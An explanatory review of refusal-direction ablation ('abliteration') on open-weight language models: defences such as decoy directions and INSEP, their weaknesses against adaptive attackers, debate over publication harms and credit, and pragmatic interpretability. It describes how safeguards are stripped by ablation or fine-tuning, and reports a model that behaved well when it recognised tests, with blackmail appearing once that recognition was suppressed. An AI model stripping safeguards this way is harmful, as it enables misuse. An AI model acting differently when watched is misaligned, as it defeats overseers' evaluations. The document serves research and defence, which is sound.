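Abliteration was less effective on the retrained models, and in two of the three it also lowered MMLU scores by about five points, whereas no ordinary model lost more than 1.6. The refusal figures may somewhat overstate the retrained models' resistance, because an automated judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, and a garbled reply can pass as safe. After abliteration, 11% of the retrained Llama-2's replies were incoherent. The models were also small and were tested only against the standard attack.

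*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal mechanism in place and edits the model to produce a strong extra signal on harmful prompts, in directions perpendicular to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares average activations then finds mostly this decoy, and removing it leaves refusal working. After standard ablation, Llama-3 8B complied with 85% of harmful requests without the defence and 1.8% with it. With the defence, the rate stayed at or below 10% across six model families. The decoys had to be optimised for each model, since random ones only lowered the Llama rate to 72%.

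The opposite approach is to shrink the difference that the attacker measures. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, did this by training a model to reduce the following quantity, measured along the refusal direction:

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

If harmful prompts average 4 along the direction, harmless ones average 0 and each group has a variance of 1, separability is 4²/(1 + 1) = 8. Moving the harmful average to 1 lowers separability to 0.5, and the two groups overlap heavily. A model could also reach low separability by losing its ability to refuse, so the training rewards it for keeping its original refusals and its ordinary answers.

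Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. ReFAT, ART and AMRA were designed to resist abliteration, while Representation Rerouting, LAT and Booster aim at safety more broadly. A classifier scored how harmful the models' answers were under five attacks. The overall score multiplies the absence of harm by the share of MMLU accuracy the model kept and by the lowest of its three scores for coherence, answering the question asked and avoiding over-refusal. This prevents a broken model from ranking first just because its answers are harmless.

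| Defence | Harm after standard abliteration, Qwen2.5 7B (lower is better) | Replies that answer the question, Qwen2.5 7B | Overall score, mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.995 | 0.799 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.797 | 0.987 | 0.563 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.966 | 0.556 |
| LAT | 0.608 | 0.833 | 0.517 |
| Booster | 0.432 | 0.984 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.801 | 0.987 | 0.469 |
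| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.988 | 0.391 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.041 | 0.527 | 0.378 |

AMRA has the lowest harm in the table, but nearly half its replies don't answer the question. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight models.

The team ranked its own method, INSEP, first, which warrants some suspicion, especially because it ran the rival defences at their published default settings. When the team tuned Representation Rerouting on Qwen2.5 7B, its overall score rose from 0.459 to 0.763, which closed most of the gap with INSEP's 0.864. The comparison also leaves out the longer refusals and the decoys. INSEP still looks like the best of the seven defences, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

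How well a defence works also depends heavily on the model. When Muhamed and colleagues tested Representation Rerouting, also called Circuit Breakers, standard ablation succeeded on 1.1% of harmful requests with Llama-3 8B and 77.6% with Qwen3 8B.

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often. Against adaptive attackers on Llama-3 8B, the decoy defence let through 65% of harmful requests at worst, and the best trained defence let through 58%. Brugere and colleagues left one kind of adaptive attacker untested, and they say INSEP makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Neither team tested fine-tuning, which is still an option when abliteration is blocked. For now these defences can hinder someone running standard software on a downloaded model, but they can't secure the weights against a determined expert.

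### What the defences reveal about refusal

In the experiment with longer refusals, the attack removed most refusals from models given ordinary training but few from the same base models given the altered training. How much of refusal one direction controls therefore depends partly on how developers teach models to refuse. The 2024 team studied models that mostly refuse with stock phrases, which may partly explain its result.

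When abliteration fails, refusal may have spread out, or the method may have missed a direction that still exists. The decoys show that the second is possible, because they leave refusal as concentrated as before and only spoil the attacker's estimate of where it is. Abu Shairah and colleagues favour the explanation that refusal spread out. In their ordinary models, abliteration shrank the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts by 26% to 38%, but in the retrained ones by only 10% to 18%. A badly estimated direction could produce the same pattern. Searching for directions by optimisation, as Wollschläger and colleagues did, would be a better test because it doesn't start from averages.

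### Did publishing it do harm?

The team discussed the risk of misuse at the time. Nanda thought publication was clearly fine, because researchers already knew that cheap fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards. Anyone who cared enough would do that, and with open-weight models, one such person could share the modified model with everyone else. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, which supports Nanda's point about cost.

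Nanda has since written that he was wrong about one part of this, because "there was real demand". He guesses that abliteration caught on because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it. He still believes the paper made little difference to whether stripped models were available. He had hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile open-weight safeguards are, but he isn't sure that this led to any change.

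The timing fits both halves of his view. In Sokhansanj's data, growth in the number of modified models was already accelerating in mid-2023, a year before the preprint, but the biggest growth came just after it, in the second half of 2024. Developers were also releasing many new models in those years, so the dates can't establish a cause. But abliterated models now outnumber the alternatives, and some of the people who made them probably wouldn't have bothered with fine-tuning. Stripped models would probably have existed without the paper, but it probably had a large effect on how many there are and how easily people can get one for the latest release.

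Harm from that extra convenience is much harder to establish, because people run these models on their own machines, where nobody can see what they ask. NPR found only anecdotes, including a pro-ISIS chat room user's claim to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering the finished models to everyone.

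The stakes are also higher than in 2024 because open-weight models have become more capable. Stokel-Walker describes tests by Anthropic in September 2026 in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers removed its safeguards. That October, Hugging Face took down one abliterated version marketed for cyberattacks and left similar ones up. Arditi said he felt "a bit torn" about the models his work made possible.

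## What does the result say about how to do interpretability?

Parts of the 2024 result were not new. Several groups had already extracted directions from contrasting prompts and used them to steer models, and in 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues had erased concepts such as parts of speech at every layer of a model. In their April post, Arditi and colleagues called it "unsurprising" that adding a direction made models refuse. The new part, they claimed, was reliably removing refusal while the model still wrote sensible text.

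### The dispute over credit

The closest earlier work was *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. In one section, they extracted a direction from harmful and harmless instructions in Vicuna 13B, an open-weight chat model. Adding the direction raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points, and amplifying it when it was weak made the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

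The April post did not originally cite this paper. Hendrycks posted a comment from Zou saying that the section "shows exactly this". Zou also pointed to a notebook in the paper's code repository where adding a "harmlessness" direction jailbroke a model. In a later comment, Zou wrote that knowingly omitting the most closely related experiments generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though the norms for a blog post are weaker.

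Arditi apologised for the missing citation but denied that the work was a duplicate. He agreed that inducing refusal was already known. However, the 2023 paper did not report bypassing refusal, and the notebook, which his team had not seen, showed it for one prompt on one model. The team added a related work section and removed the post's citation instructions. Hendrycks wrote that fair coverage of the earlier paper would resolve the matter.

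Zou's best argument was that bypassing refusal only requires flipping the sign of the direction that induces it. When the refusal team later compared this with ablation, flipping the sign did work, but ablation disturbed the models less and so was an improvement.

The two teams may have found different directions. Zou and colleagues' direction still identified harmful prompts when a jailbreak suffix had stopped the model from refusing them. In this respect, it resembles the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues later separated from refusal. Under a similar attack, activation along the 2024 paper's direction weakened at the end of the prompt.

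Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, had tried to steer models away from refusing before either team published. As far as she could tell, her post was the earliest work on changing refusal by adding vectors to the residual stream, but the method made the models' output too incoherent to be useful. In a later 2023 paper, she and her colleagues could steer a model's multiple-choice answers towards or away from refusal, but could not reliably stop it from refusing in open-ended responses.

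Panickssery took the refusal team's side. In her experience, it was easy to reduce refusal or greatly increase it, but hard to remove it fully without the right vector and technique. She credited the team with working out those details and testing them on many models. Hendrycks answered that *Representation Engineering* had covered most of the same ground, including projection and weight editing. Panickssery replied that its weight editing relied on fine-tuning, and asked whether Hendrycks's team had tested the other techniques on removing refusal in particular. She wasn't neutral, since she had guided Arditi and Obeso's first refusal project and became a co-author of the published refusal paper. Still, her failed attempts are decent evidence that removing refusal fully wasn't trivial.

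### Does a working jailbreak validate the theory?

A commenter on the April post complained that refusing users' requests has little to do with aligning AI. Nanda replied that the project was primarily interpretability work, meant to check the team's understanding of model internals by testing whether it was useful on a real task. He tentatively thought it had succeeded, "though less than I would have liked".

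A sceptic in the thread disagreed, arguing that fine-tuning could already remove refusals and that the team hadn't shown that ablation improved on a well-tuned version of it. The result therefore didn't lower the sceptic's probability that "your techniques are fake".

Lawrence Chan, who had worked with Nanda on earlier interpretability research, defended the choice of problem. He thought that researchers in this field fool themselves easily. His example was his and Nanda's 2022 account of grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data. That account had turned out to be incomplete in important ways. He thought researchers could guard against this by being extremely rigorous at every step, or by using a theory to do something hard and new on a real system, because such a theory has some value even if its details are wrong.

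Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that researchers who look for anything interpretable in a model will find something, perhaps a feature for Arabic text, and learn little about whether their methods work on problems that matter. Refusal, he said, came from a fairly short list of practically important behaviours, so the team couldn't pick whatever its tools handled well. The sceptic granted that this made the result slightly better. Chan said he didn't think the result was any more grounded than other steering research.

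Fine-tuning is the right baseline for judging ablation as a way to remove refusals, but it has little bearing on whether the direction does what the team said. If the team had been wrong, erasing one direction from a space of thousands of dimensions should have either left refusals unchanged or wrecked the model. In most of the models they tested, it reduced refusals without wrecking the model. That is evidence for the team's claim however well fine-tuning works, so the sceptic's "fake" was too strong. But the later discovery of many other refusal directions showed that an intervention can work even when the theory behind it is incomplete.

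In 2024, the sceptics had the stronger argument about ablation as a tool. Nanda himself called it "a partial victory" to find a new technique somewhat worse than fine-tuning. He later noted in the same thread that people had made many abliterated models, and for that reason he counted ablation as beating baselines "on some metric".

That metric is probably convenience. The popularity of abliteration is evidence that people want it and that it is easy to do. It doesn't show that ablation removes refusals more completely than careful fine-tuning or leaves a better model behind, since most people who download a model haven't compared the two. Better evidence comes from Simon Lermen, who used ablation on Llama-3 70B to produce data for safety testing, even though he had co-written earlier work on removing safeguards by fine-tuning. But Arditi helped him, and one expert's choice is weaker evidence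 than a direct comparison of the two methods.

### Nanda's reassessment

Nanda reviewed the April post on LessWrong, probably in the winter of 2025–26, since the site's annual review opened to 2024 posts at the end of 2025.

Nanda recalled that the single direction was a fallback. After the search for a circuit stalled, Arditi thought of using some of his partial results to jailbreak a model. Nanda thought it was already standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions, so he didn't think the paper was a big deal. "I was wrong!" he wrote. It had become the most cited paper he had supervised in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, with more than 400 citations, and for a time people often named it when he asked what drew them into the field.

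He now calls it one of his favourite short examples "of how interpretability is real", because it is interesting, hard to fake and straightforward to do with interpretability techniques. His main lesson is that a compelling application is important. He also says he often meets people who wrongly believe the paper introduced steering vectors, and that the team "accidentally claimed some credit" for the broader finding about directions. Zou and Hendrycks had worried about something close to this.

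Citations measure only attention, and Nanda has an obvious interest in the paper's reputation. But his account is useful partly because it is unflattering. He says the project was influential less because it discovered something surprising about models than because it vividly demonstrated something specialists already believed.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which no longer aims to reverse-engineer models completely. In his review he wrote that the refusal paper "definitely aligns with" pragmatic interpretability, but that he didn't think it was a big influence on his shift toward it. The shift also predates the team's announcement. Wiblin (2025), who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, reports that he had already moved away from hoping for full reverse-engineering.

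The team set out its position that December in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The paper recommends choosing a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then finding a "proxy task" that researchers can measure on today's models to track progress towards that goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model, and developing complicated ones only when those fail. The team doesn't dismiss ambitious reverse-engineering, but it wants researchers to show that such work helps on tasks too, and thinks most additional researchers would do more good elsewhere.

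Nanda's leading example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after publication, was Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt like "you're in a test" and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The measured misalignment rate rose to about 8%.

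This is the same basic operation as in the refusal work, but with one pair of prompts instead of two sets of 128, and subtraction instead of ablation. It has the same weakness, because a difference between prompts can contain more than the concept the researchers wanted, just as the refusal direction might have represented harm. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the vector could have carried concepts related to misalignment and so caused some of the bad behaviour itself, though the team doesn't think it did. Several other vectors also stopped the model from talking about being tested, but did not lead it to blackmail anyone in the tests. The 8% is therefore more useful as evidence that the original 0% was misleading than as an estimate of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

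The other example was the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. At first the researchers measured how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations, and Nanda said he learned little from that. The researchers learned more when they tried to use the autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler methods such as steering vectors did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

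Refusal is a known concept in this sense, since anyone can write prompts that call for it. In the 2024 thread, Nanda was excited about using sparse autoencoders to improve on the refusal direction, although he wasn't sure they would. They later helped researchers find what feeds into the direction, which fits the pattern he described.

The refusal paper appears only once in Google DeepMind's post, as an example of testing an explanation by its predictions. If one direction mediates refusal, ablating it should jailbreak the model. The team distinguishes contributions to method, which researchers must compare with baselines, from contributions to understanding, which must lead to non-trivial predictions that come true. By that standard, Nanda and the sceptic were both partly right in 2024. The prediction about refusal came true, but researchers still needed a comparison with fine-tuning to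 justify ablation as a method.

### The case for understanding more

Some critics thought the new approach would discourage important science. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them, and considering only plans likely to be useful within ten years. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The refusal project gives both sides a little support, because curiosity about a circuit led to the partial results, and the paper mattered because those results had a practical use.

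*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* attacks the use of baselines more directly. It argues that interpretability takes extra work that methods ignoring a model's internals avoid, so judging both on the same task favours whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This objection has some force for refusal, because researchers could have achieved a perfect jailbreak score while knowing almost nothing about why the model refuses.

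The best reply, also from December 2025, was *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which an interpretability researcher at OpenAI wrote in a personal capacity. It compared pragmatic methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugger would expose several wrong assumptions at once. Fixes that nobody understands also tend to stop working without warning, which matters if future AI differs greatly from today's.

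The reply also described progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does this in models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. The researcher also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. A commenter doubted that a human could hold a full explanation of a large model. Models often compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes it hard to tell what that component did. This may be part of why Llama-2 kept refusing after Arditi and Obeso switched off the six heads.

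The refusal project stopped short of finding a circuit, so it didn't explain how a model computes the direction or how the direction produces a refusal. Later studies have explained only parts of this, and the gap had practical consequences. The 2024 team couldn't explain why ablation worked so much less well on Llama-2 with its usual system prompt, and the single-direction account didn't predict that GPT-OSS-20B would resist ablation so well. The OpenAI researcher's warning about fixes that nobody understands applies to both cases.

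Months of searching for the circuit had given the team little insight, and the clearest later advance, the separation of harmfulness from refusal, again came from taking differences in means. The team was therefore not clearly wrong to stop searching. But a developer still has to try ablation on a new model to find out whether it works.
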